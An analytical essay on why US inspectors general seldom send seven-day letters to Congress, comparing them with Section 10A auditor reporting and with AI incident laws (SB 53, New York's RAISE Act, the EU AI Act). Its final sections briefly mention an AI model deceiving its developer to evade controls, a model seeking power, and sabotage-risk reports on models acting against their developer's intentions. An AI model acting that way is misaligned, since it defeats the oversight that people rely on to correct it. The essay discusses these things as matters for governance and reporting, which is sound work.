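In 2011 GAO reported that only one IG had used the letter. It explained that IGs and agencies generally resolve issues before the IG needs to send one. This is plausible because a secretary who learns that a payment system is losing money usually wants it fixed as much as the IG does.

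However, GAO relied mainly on IGs' own accounts, and an IG who had let a serious problem slide would be unlikely to admit it. The explanation also fits the Act badly. Congress intended the letter as an early warning, but IGs use it as a last resort. The Act requires an IG to report a particularly serious or flagrant problem "immediately" and makes no exception for problems that the agency agrees to fix, so an IG who followed it strictly would write before the agency had time to settle anything.

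An IG could reply that a problem the agency corrects within days was never *particularly* serious. That argument is reasonable for a missing document, but much less so for stolen money or a falsified safety inspection, which remain serious even after the agency promises to improve.

Early settlement also can't explain why some disputes, such as the one at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), last for years without a known seven-day letter.

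### Why a low count proves little

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how hard it is to learn anything from the number of letters inspectors general send.

Suppose an IG asks an agency head to do something and threatens to send a letter if the head refuses. Complying would do the head between 0 (trivial) and 10 (very painful) units of harm, spread evenly across disputes. A letter would do 10 units of harm. Let *p* be the probability that the IG sends the letter if the head refuses, and assume that the head knows *p*. Refusing then does 10*p* units of harm on average, so the head complies whenever complying would do less harm than that.

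Because the costs are spread evenly, a share *p* of agency heads give way and 1 − *p* refuse. After a refusal, the IG sends a letter with probability *p*, so the average number of letters per dispute is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Chance that the IG follows through (*p*) | Agency gives way, per 100 disputes | IG sends a letter | Agency refuses and IG sends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 81 |
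| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Letters are most common when agency heads can't tell whether an IG will carry out a threat to send one. No letters are sent if every IG would carry out the threat, because agency heads always give way, or if no IG would.

The ambiguity is worst when inspectors general send very few letters, as they do in practice. If 300 serious disputes produced a single letter, *p* would have to be about 0.003 or about 0.997, which would mean that agencies gave way in either one dispute or 299.

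The model favors the threat by assuming that a letter always hurts an official at least as much as complying does. Suppose instead that the harm from complying ranges from 0 to 12 while the harm from a letter stays at 10. Officials would then refuse to comply in one dispute out of six, even if they were certain that a letter would follow, and the IG would send one each time. The Chemical Safety Board's chairman seems to have considered complying worse than a letter. If even a few other officials did too, dozens of offices making credible threats over decades should have produced more letters than they did. This is a modest reason to doubt that the threat explains most of the rarity of letters.

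To settle the question, researchers would need data on disputes that ended without a letter, including how often IGs threatened to send one, whether the agency then complied, and what the IG did if it refused. The IG's response to a refusal would be the most informative, because *p* in the model is the share of refusals that lead to a letter. Dates would also help, since an agency that ignored requests for three months and complied two days after a warning was probably responding to the warning.

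GAO could collect all this information in another anonymous survey. Representative Darrell Issa's 2012 questions to IGs covered letters and unreported problems but, judging by news accounts, not threats. Semiannual reports could partly substitute for a survey because IGs must describe in them any agency refusals to provide information. A researcher could check how many of those refusals led to a letter, but would miss disputes that IGs dropped without reporting them.

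### The Las Vegas conference and Issa's objection

Issa objected that Congress stays uninformed even when a threat to notify it works. In his letter to the 73 IGs, quoted in Nextgov's *Issa demands IGs keep reform committee informed* (2012), he criticized them for using "the specter of communication with Congress for leverage" and wanted them to give Congress the information directly. His main example was a scandal at the General Services Administration (GSA).

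In October 2010, GSA staff from four western regions held a training conference in Las Vegas that cost more than $850,000. The agency's deputy administrator asked the IG, Brian Miller, to investigate. Miller gave the agency an interim report on May 3, 2011, and briefed the administrator, Martha Johnson, two weeks later. He published the final report on April 2, 2012, and Johnson resigned that day (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Addressing GSA's Culture of Wasteful Spending*, 2012 hearing).

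The final report came 335 days after the interim one. If Miller had sent a seven-day letter with his interim findings, Congress would have had it by May 10, 2011. According to Issa, the White House knew of the investigation as early as that month, and Congress could have reconsidered the agency's funding if it had known too.

Miller had tried to settle the problem with the agency first. At the briefing, his deputy told Johnson that an interim report was very unusual and that its purpose was to help her prevent further abuses. Johnson put a new supervisor over Jeff Neely, the regional official and chief organizer of the conference, but she also gave him a good performance rating and a bonus of more than $9,000. She testified that performance and conduct were separate processes, and that she had only inconclusive findings to go on. She hadn't looked at the IG's slides and couldn't remember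 the meeting.

Johnson had some reason for caution, because in July 2011 Miller's deputy had emailed the agency advising it to take no personnel action until the final report. Still, nobody had told her to give Neely a bonus, and Miller testified that she was free to withhold it.

The case is strong evidence that telling only the agency can leave Congress uninformed for a long time. It is weaker evidence about threats, because Miller doesn't seem to have made one and apparently waited because his investigation wasn't finished. When Issa scolded him in April 2012, Miller conceded that his office needed to come to the committee "sooner, much sooner". That July he wrote directly to the committees responsible for his agency, as he told another House committee in *Statement of Honorable Brian D. Miller* (2012).

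Issa's objection to threatening a seven-day letter is stronger than his example. A threat works only if the agency head can avoid the letter by giving way, so the IG is in effect offering not to send it in return. If the problem was particularly serious or flagrant, the Act required the letter, and the IG should not have bargained over it. If the problem didn't meet that standard, the IG was threatening to use a procedure that didn't apply.

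Disputes over access to information are the main exception. The problem in these cases is the agency's refusal to provide records, so an IG who drops the threat to send a letter once the agency hands them over has hidden very little from Congress. But if an agency has been misusing grants and the IG drops the threat in return for a promise to stop, the IG has kept Congress from learning about the misuse.

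The IGs defended their discretion at another hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Where Are All the Watchdogs?* (2012). Issa proposed a "new interpretation" of their duty to keep Congress informed. Anything an IG considered significant enough to tell the agency head would also have to go to Congress in due course, with allowances for sensitive law enforcement matters. Phyllis Fong, the Agriculture Department's IG and chair of the IGs' council, said that under the existing practice, IGs take urgent issues to the agency immediately so that it can deal with them, then go to Congress as quickly as they reasonably can. She said this involved "some discretion and some judgment".

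Fong's sequence of agency first, then Congress, makes sense when a problem is getting worse by the day, because only the agency can stop it. But it doesn't justify a long delay in telling Congress, since an IG can call the committee later the same day. A better argument for discretion is that agency officials may become guarded if every frank warning also goes to a committee. At the same hearing, Miller quoted a former IG, Sherman Funk, who compared reporting to both the agency and Congress to "straddling a barbed wire fence".

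Issa's rule might also send the committees so many notices that the important ones would be harder to spot. A short deadline for telling Congress after any interim report would have covered the GSA case with much less paperwork.

### Easier ways to tell Congress

IGs who want Congress to know about a problem can usually just tell it. The Department of Transportation's IG office described, in its reply to Issa, how it did this without seven-day letters (DOT OIG 2012). It briefed committee staff on new issues, called and emailed them, and helped draft legislation related to its findings. Every month it sent committee staff a summary of its recent audits, testimony and public investigative results.

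These routes let the IG choose the timing and correct the account later. A phone call also doesn't require the IG to declare that the agency has a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, a phrase an agency head will almost certainly take as an accusation.

An IG can also issue a management alert, a short warning published or sent to the agency before an audit or investigation is finished. On February 10, 2025, the IG at the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) published a five-page notice of this kind. It concerned $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid that the government had committed but not yet paid out, according to Pasternak (2026) in *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The IG warned that staff cuts and a funding pause had undermined two of the main checks on how recipients used such aid. Anyone in Congress could read the notice that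 day, whereas a seven-day letter could have taken until February 17 to reach them.

The 2016 rule about sending recommendations directly to committees covers any alert that contains recommendations. But the rule came too late to explain why IGs sent no letters between 1990 and early 1998. So did the 2008 law that, according to the Congressional Research Service, created the duty to post all completed audits and reports on IGs' websites.

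Telephones and briefings were already available in the 1980s, when IGs sent about one seven-day letter a year, so their availability alone may not explain why the letters are rare now. The early IGs may have relied on formal letters until they knew the committee staff well enough to call them, but no survey seems to have covered this.

In 2025 and 2026, the inspectors general at the Education Department and the Department of Homeland Security wrote directly to congressional committees about agencies that were refusing to cooperate. Both disputes could plausibly have justified a seven-day letter, but neither inspector general sent one. A successful threat to send the letter, or a settlement, doesn't explain why, because both inspectors general still complained to Congress in detail.

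Issa complained that IGs neglected informal channels as well as the seven-day letter, according to Federal News Network, and the GSA case supports him. A call is also a poor substitute for a letter in some ways, because it may reach one friendly staff member instead of several committees and leaves little record for a later chairman to find. A seven-day letter gives the committees a written finding and the agency a chance to respond.

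### A vague threshold and unfinished evidence

IGs can also wait because the Act doesn't define the threshold for sending a letter. Paul Light, a professor of public service at New York University, wanted Congress to clarify when an IG should send one. He told Government Executive, in *Lawmaker seeks more frequent alerts from inspectors general* (2012), that a letter couldn't reveal the nature of an investigation that might lead to criminal action, but he thought it could certainly cover a major breakdown in an agency's operations.

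In the same article Donald Kettl, then dean of the public policy school at the University of Maryland, defended waiting. He said investigators deserve "a careful quiet look before suspicions go public". He argued that an unfounded allegation could expose managers to intense publicity, and that early disclosure would encourage people to make allegations just to embarrass an agency. A seven-day letter can stay confidential, which partly answers his concern, but the IG can't control what a committee does with it, and a chairman who dislikes the administration may publish it the same day.

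Evidence can arrive in stages, as it did in the GSA investigation. By May 2011 Miller's office knew enough about the spending to give the agency a detailed presentation. Much of the evidence that Neely had intimidated employees came later, including a witness's statement that one person who raised concerns was "squashed like a bug." By the time of the hearing, the office was also investigating possible bribery at the agency, and a careless early letter might have alerted suspects.

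Miller could have written only about the spending. Incomplete evidence is usually a good reason to send a short, careful letter rather than none.

The law's vague wording probably makes it easier for IGs to act on their other reasons for not sending a letter. An IG who would rather call a committee or give the agency another month can do so without clearly breaking the law. But vagueness can't explain why the letters seem to have stopped in the 1990s, since the wording stayed the same. Congress could test how much vagueness matters by setting a firm threshold for one category, such as an agency's refusal to hand over records for more than 30 days, and seeing whether letters in that category become common.

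### What a letter can cost the IG

An IG needs the agency head's help long after any single dispute, because staff have to sit for interviews and managers have to carry out recommendations that the IG can't enforce. A letter that embarrasses the head may make this harder. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but IGs must consider it.

An IG can also lose the job. In GAO's 1999 study, 15 percent of presidential IGs said they lacked the independence to accomplish their mission, compared with 27 percent of agency-appointed IGs. That difference is expected, since agency heads can remove the IGs they appoint but not presidential IGs. Some IGs suggested that the law should allow removal only for cause.

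Fear of the agency head doesn't seem to be the main reason seven-day letters are rare. If it were, presidential IGs should have sent more of them, but neither group sent any in the period GAO covered. The Postal Service's IG also has unusual protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that this IG can be removed only for cause, and only if at least seven of the nine postal governors agree. None of the four letters that became public between 2009 and 2019 came from that office, though one office is limited evidence.

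The risk of removal for presidential IGs has changed since January 2025. Before then, presidents had rarely removed them individually; Pasternak counts one removal under Obama and one under Biden. President Trump fired 17 IGs on January 24, 2025, and at least four more by March 2026. The first 17 received identical emails citing "changing priorities," and their removals took effect immediately, despite the 30-day notice rule.

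The mass firing is poor evidence that writing to Congress puts an IG's job at risk. It came within days of the inauguration, and everyone fired received the same explanation, so an IG who had never criticized anybody could have been fired too.

The later removals are more worrying for an IG considering escalating a dispute. Trump fired USAID's IG, Paul Martin, the day after his office published its notice about humanitarian aid. The acting IGs at the Education Department and the Federal Housing Finance Agency also lost their posts soon after complaining to Congress or, reportedly, while preparing to. In 2020 Trump had also fired Michael Atkinson, who said it was for handling the Ukraine complaint properly. The timing doesn't establish a motive in every case, but the removals can still deter other IGs.

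The documents published or sent in 2025 weren't described as seven-day letters, which suggests that IGs risk being fired for criticizing the administration by any route. But a seven-day letter may also give the administration a week's warning before Congress sees it, because it goes to the agency head first. If the President removed the IG during that week, the agency head would still have to forward the letter, but the person most likely to notice a missing letter would be gone. An IG who writes directly to the committees may still be fired, but Congress will already have the complaint.

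The alternatives may also be getting weaker. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes canceled IG reports and deleted web pages. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in 2025 the administration put a hold on funding for the IGs' council, which runs Oversight.gov.

One acting IG was optimistic and praised the administration's focus on fraud, according to Newhouse's *Despite firings, acting IG says it’s “the best time…”* (2026). That optimism may well be justified for offices pursuing scammers, because a case against an outside criminal rarely embarrasses the agency head. It is much less relevant to seven-day letters that accuse an agency's own leaders.

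The recent removals can't explain why letters were rare before 2025, but they may have changed what a low count means. If they reduced the chance that an IG follows through from 0.9 to 0.1, IGs in the model would still send nine letters per 100 disputes. But the number of disputes in which the agency refused and the IG sent no letter would rise from one to 81, and a committee couldn't detect that increase by counting only the letters.

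## Duties on private companies to report serious problems outside

An IG who can't persuade the agency head to act can still call a congressional committee, but a company's chief auditor has no equivalent outside body. Only shareholders, regulators and courts are above the board of directors, which oversees management, and they don't normally see internal audit reports.

Some laws require companies to disclose serious problems to an outside body. The closest counterpart to the seven-day letter is in US securities law, and it has the backstop that the Inspector General Act lacks. Newer AI laws also set reporting deadlines, but they mostly rely on companies to report on themselves.

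### How far an internal auditor can go

A company's internal audit unit checks its controls and reports to the board as well as to management. The profession's rules, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), are professional standards rather than law. They took effect on January 9, 2025, a year after their release, according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024).

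Standard 11.5 covers risks that management has accepted. Suppose auditors report that a factory's fire alarms are unreliable, and the plant manager postpones the repair for a year. The chief auditor should first try to agree on a plan with the manager. If that fails, the chief auditor must discuss the risk with senior management and, if they don't resolve it, take it to the board, which decides what to do next. Under the standard, the chief auditor is not responsible for resolving the risk, and no step has a deadline in days.

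The chief auditor has to escalate only if the risk exceeds the company's own "risk appetite or risk tolerance". The previous wording, in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Standard 2600*, covered any risk that "may be unacceptable to the organization". Both versions depend on how much risk the company is willing to accept. That is sensible when the company's owners would bear the loss, but it protects outsiders poorly, because a company that accepts more risk gives its chief auditor less to escalate.

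If the board does nothing, the standards neither require the chief auditor to report outside the company nor completely rule it out. Auditors who find a legal violation must report it to someone with the authority to act, "as specified in laws, regulations, and applicable policies and procedures". If a law names a regulator, the auditor must follow that law. Otherwise the auditor follows the company's own policy, which will usually keep the matter inside the company.

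Auditors may not give confidential information to unauthorized people unless they have a legal or professional duty to do so. Before sending a final report outside the company, the chief auditor must consult lawyers or senior management where the rules call for it, unless the law provides otherwise. Managers may therefore be consulted about releasing a report that criticizes them.

The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, regards taking a problem to the board after being overruled as ordinary audit work, not whistleblowing. Whether to report the problem outside the organization is the auditor's own professional decision. Before doing so, the auditor should have substantial, credible evidence of wrongdoing and believe that a legal, professional or ethical obligation requires further action. The Chartered IIA's *Position paper* quotes this test from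 an older practice advisory on sharing sensitive information outside the chain of command.

The test is reasonable, but it relies heavily on one employee's courage. While an IG who briefs a committee is doing the job Congress created, an internal auditor who calls a regulator may be risking a career with only whistleblower law for protection.

### Section 10A, step by step

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, places a reporting duty on a company's outside auditor, the accounting firm that checks its financial statements. It covers companies with securities registered in the US and those waiting for a registration to take effect. The regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

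Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor learns that the company may have broken the law. It works out whether this is likely and what it could cost, including fines and damages. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
2. The auditor sees whether the company deals with the problem. It must report directly to the board if the illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements, nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects that failure to justify resigning or departing from its standard audit report.
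3. The company has one business day after the board receives this report to notify the SEC. It must also give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must either resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day.
5. An auditor that resigns must still send the SEC its report by the same deadline.

The SEC gets the auditor's report whether or not the auditor resigns. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) describes the auditor's options as resigning or reporting, which makes resignation sound like a way to avoid reporting.

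If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor has until the end of Wednesday to do so. An agency head who received a seven-day letter that Monday would have until the following Monday to send it to Congress, and no one else would be required to send it if the agency head didn't.

The most important part of this design is the copy of the SEC notice that Section 10A requires a company to give its auditor. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy, it must act on its own duty to report, and it doesn't have to find out why the copy is missing. An IG has no right to similar proof that the agency head forwarded a letter.

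Section 10A also gives the auditor an incentive to report. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over the findings in a report it sends to the SEC under these rules. If the auditor willfully fails to send one, the SEC can impose a civil penalty on it and on anyone else who caused the failure.

### A chance to fix the problem first

Under Section 10A, the auditor reports to the board only if the company has failed to correct the problem. The Inspector General Act has no such condition, though in practice IGs often try to settle a problem informally first. Section 10A makes that step explicit, so an auditor who gives the board time to act is following the law.

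The drawback is that the SEC may never hear about an illegal act that the company corrects in time. That is acceptable for accounting, since correcting the figures undoes much of the harm to investors, but it would be less acceptable for a falsified safety test on a product that people already use.

The duty to notify the SEC is also limited to illegal acts that have a material effect on the company's financial statements, though the acts can violate any law. A dangerous practice can therefore fall outside the rule if it is legal or would cost the company only a small fine.

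The auditor isn't fully independent either. The board's audit committee appoints the firm, pays it and oversees its work. The committee's members must be independent of management, which helps, but the arrangement still resembles that of an agency-appointed IG. Unlike an IG, who has only one agency, a large accounting firm has many clients and can survive losing one.

### About five notices a year

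GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) counted 29 Section 10A reports from 1996, when the rule took effect, through May 15, 2003. Only six had come in by December 14, 1999. The reports covered matters such as improperly booked revenue and undisclosed stock option costs.

SEC officials told GAO that they investigate every report. Of the 29 companies, eight had faced SEC action and ten were under active investigation. The SEC had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, some because the company had gone out of business or had very few assets, and others because the company had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC. Congress responds less consistently to IGs' letters, as the long wait for a hearing on the Chemical Safety Board showed.

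The later figures are similar. The SEC put the average at about five reports a year over the rule's first 29 years, or roughly 145 in all. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) explains that the agency let its approval lapse in 2021 because a requirement producing fewer than ten reports a year does not count as a "collection of information" under federal paperwork rules.

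Representatives of the accounting profession's main US association explained the low count much as the IGs did, telling GAO that management or the board usually takes timely action once it learns of an illegal act. Like the IGs, they had an interest in being believed. The SEC partly supports their explanation, writing that the duty gives auditors "additional leverage" to make management correct illegal acts.

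The evidence here is better than for IGs, though, because the SEC looks for reports that auditors should have sent. Its staff read the letters that accounting firms send when they stop working for a client, and the forms on which companies announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. An auditor who resigns without reporting a problem therefore still leaves records that the SEC can check. Companies filed about 2,800 of the forms in fiscal 2002, around half of them because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had collapsed.

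Besides the six reports, the SEC identified seven cases in which an auditor might have been required to report, according to GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000). The SEC cleared four and was pursuing enforcement in the other three. By May 2003, it had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report. Six had settled, five of them with suspensions of one to ten years from practicing before the SEC.

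Seven alleged failures against 29 reports is about one failure for every four reports. The true ratio is probably worse, because the SEC can't detect every auditor who stays silent. GAO also reported that the SEC processed about 600 enforcement cases in one year, and 23 percent of them involved accounting or auditing. That is nearly 140 cases, almost five times the number of Section 10A reports over more than seven years. The SEC therefore learns about most accounting trouble in other ways, though not necessarily because auditors concealed it. In many of those cases, the auditor may have known nothing or the company may have acted in time.

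Section 10A has strict deadlines, penalties and a backstop, but it also produces very few reports. Its record therefore doesn't support the idea that seven-day letters are rare because they lack a backstop. GAO's surveys in 1998 and 2011 found one seven-day letter in roughly 660 office-years (an office-year is one IG's office operating for one year). If Section 10A covered only 5,000 companies, five notices a year would be one per 1,000 company-years. The comparison is crude, since a federal department is much larger than a typical listed company and the two reporting thresholds differ.

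The backstop is valuable because of what happens after someone has written a report. GAO and the SEC don't say how many notices auditors sent because a company had failed to send its own. That number would be the most direct measure of how often the backstop was needed.

### California's SB 53

No AI law imposes a duty like the outside auditor's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, comes closest to combining an urgent report with a periodic one. It applies to frontier AI developers, which it defines as companies that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

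A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law defines a critical safety incident much more precisely than the Inspector General Act defines "serious" or "flagrant". It includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or a loss of control over a model, but only if it kills or injures someone. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

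The last category covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer has to report this even if it causes no harm. For most other dangers, the developer has to report only after people have been hurt. If thieves copy the weights and nobody is injured, for example, the developer doesn't have to report the theft.

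The periodic report concerns models that a company uses internally, often before the public knows they exist. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. The summary is due every three months by default, twice as often as an IG's semiannual report, but a developer may choose another reasonable schedule. Because the company writes both the assessment and the summary, the report is more like the agency head's companion report than an IG's.

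Legislators weakened several parts of the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly's *SB 53*, an earlier draft would have required annual audits by outside firms from 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require these audits. A later analysis from the California Legislature lists other changes, including making the internal-use summaries confidential and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

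Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident or send a required summary. That is more than an agency head faces for holding back a seven-day letter. But $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and most large developers earn far more. A single penalty of that size would rarely be material to the company's accounts, so breaking SB 53 would seldom trigger a Section 10A notice.

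The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but it can choose whether to pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Outsiders will have no official count of incidents until the office releases its first annual summary, which is due on January 1, 2027, and will leave out identifying details.

### The employee channel in California

SB 53 also requires large developers to let some employees report anonymously inside the company if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

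This exception keeps a complaint away from the person accused, which the seven-day rule does not do. However, the complaint still goes only to people inside the company.

A company may not retaliate against an employee who reports a danger or violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it exists. This part of the law doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services as a protected recipient, even though that office receives the company's reports. Members of the public can report incidents to the office, and California's general whistleblower law may protect an employee who does so.

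SB 53 gives internal auditors no specific role, but its whistleblower protections cover some of them. The protections apply to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An auditor who tests the security of model weights would probably qualify, but one who checks travel expenses would not. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, so auditors may not be covered if a company outsources its internal audit work.

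A developer's own risk framework could also give auditors a role. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including its internal governance practices, and must comply with it. If the developer promised in the framework that internal auditors would review every internal-use assessment, skipping that review would expose it to a penalty, but the developer decides whether to make that promise.

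### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul approved the first version in December 2025 and signed the final one on March 27, 2026.

The act's incident deadline is considerably shorter than California's. Developers will have 72 hours after identifying a qualifying incident to report it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. This gives a company that wants to avoid reporting less time to convince itself that an incident doesn't qualify. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

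The reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. All frontier developers will have to report incidents, but the office and the attorney general can enforce certain duties only against large developers, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. The public will be able to report incidents too.

California and New York require identical risk frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York, like California, therefore lets each developer decide what role, if any, its internal auditors play in the framework. The new office can make rules and may fill in some of the details.

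### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU has the broadest definition of an incident. Under the EU AI Act (2024), companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

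In the EU, serious incidents include those that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property or the environment. They also include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. In California, a single death counts only if it results from unauthorized access to a model's weights or a loss of control.

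The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply, replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to make its first report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. It must then send updates until it has resolved the incident, and a final report after that.

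Under the code, signatories also give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model, with limited exceptions. For their most capable models, they generally update the report at least every six months. That is the same interval as an IG's semiannual report, but the company is describing its own product.

The duty to report incidents has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, which a board is much more likely to notice than California's $1 million. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the duty may not cover an accident with an unreleased model.

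Of the three sets of AI rules, only the EU's code mentions internal auditors. It requires signatories to assign someone, such as a chief audit executive, to check that their risk management is adequate. This person gives assurance to the board in its supervisory role or to another independent body, not to the AI Office, so the auditor's report goes no further than it would under the profession's own standards. An auditor who goes further has some protection, because the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

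### Who has to send what

| Rule | Who sends it | Who receives it | Trigger | Deadline | Internal auditor's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit standards | Chief auditor | Board | Unresolved risk above the company's tolerance | None in days | Makes the report |
| Section 10A | Company, or outside auditor if the company fails to | SEC | Uncorrected illegal act, material to the accounts | One business day, then one more for the auditor | None |
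| SB 53, incidents | Frontier AI developer | California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | None |
| SB 53, internal use | Large developer | California Office of Emergency Services | Assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | None, unless the company's framework provides one |
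| SB 53, employee channel | Employee who works on incident risk | Company, then its officers and directors | Good-faith belief in a specific danger or a violation | Shared at least quarterly | Can use it if the job qualifies |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier AI developer | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | None, unless the company's framework provides one |
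| EU AI Act and code, incidents | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | None |
| EU code, model report | Company that signed the code | AI Office | Release of a model, then updates | By release; generally every six months for the most capable models | May check risk management for the board |

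Suppose the internal auditors of a large AI developer discover that hundreds of employees can copy the weights of its most capable model. Nobody has stolen anything yet, and management decides to fix the problem after the next product launch, six months away.

The chief auditor takes the problem to the board, which sides with management. California's law doesn't require a report because there has been no critical safety incident. New York's law, once it takes effect, probably won't require one either, and the EU's five-day deadline applies to a breach, not to a weakness that might lead to one. Section 10A applies only if the company has broken the law in a way that materially affects its accounts.

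The company may have violated SB 53 if its published framework promised tighter control over the weights. An auditor responsible for assessing that risk could then tell the attorney general and would be legally protected, but SB 53 does not require the auditor to do so. If the auditor stays quiet, nobody else in or outside the company has a duty like the accounting firm's to make sure a regulator finds out.

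## How an AI company's audit unit could have both channels

An AI developer wouldn't need a new law to let its chief auditor report concerns without going through the board. It would first need a chief auditor, and it is unclear whether any leading developer has one as the auditing profession defines the role.

### What exists now

Schuett (2023) makes the main case for such a unit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Outside directors work part-time and rely on information from executives, who may say what they think the board wants to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a chief auditor tells it how far to trust that estimate. For example, several developers have promised to pause work if their safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities. A pause is very expensive, so the people who make that judgment have a strong reason to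 find the safeguards adequate. An auditor could sit in on their meetings and check their judgment.

Schuett also wants the unit to hear from whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and their research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. The unit could take the case to the board and advise the engineer on other steps. Schuett does not propose that the unit itself report to anyone outside the company.

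When Schuett updated his article in 2024, no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit unit. He relied on public information, so he could have missed one with a different name. At the end of 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues) found outside tests of particular models and ordinary security certificates, but "little evidence" that anyone was checking governance across a whole company. Some developers may have created a unit since then, because signatories to the EU's code of practice are supposed to assign someone to do this kind of checking.

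Existing teams do parts of the job. Schuett mentions an Anthropic team that tries to show how the company's own alignment methods could fail. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The group of leaders is not an audit unit, because it helps make the decisions an auditor would check.

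### A routine report that outsiders already read

Anthropic has come closest to a semiannual report. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models would act against its intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own employees and one by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The company then issued broader risk reports in February and August 2026, six months apart.

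METR sees more than the public does. For a review in March 2026, it received an unredacted version of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and later a revised one (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to change the public version to match the revision, and promised to update its review if the new public text differed in ways that affected its opinions. That promise makes it harder for a company to publish a different document from the one it showed its reviewer.

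Anthropic's February risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May. METR wrote in the updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

METR also used non-public material for this review. It published both versions, with appendixes explaining how it did the work and how the versions differed. Readers without access to that material could still learn that someone who had seen it found the company's case too weak.

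Anthropic has also published some embarrassing material itself. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several lapses the company disclosed in August, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

A redaction can protect a secret and still mislead readers. If a company withheld examples of its monitoring failing, someone who read only the public version would think the monitoring worked better than it does. Someone who has read the full version can correct this by stating publicly whether the missing material would make readers more or less worried, without revealing it.

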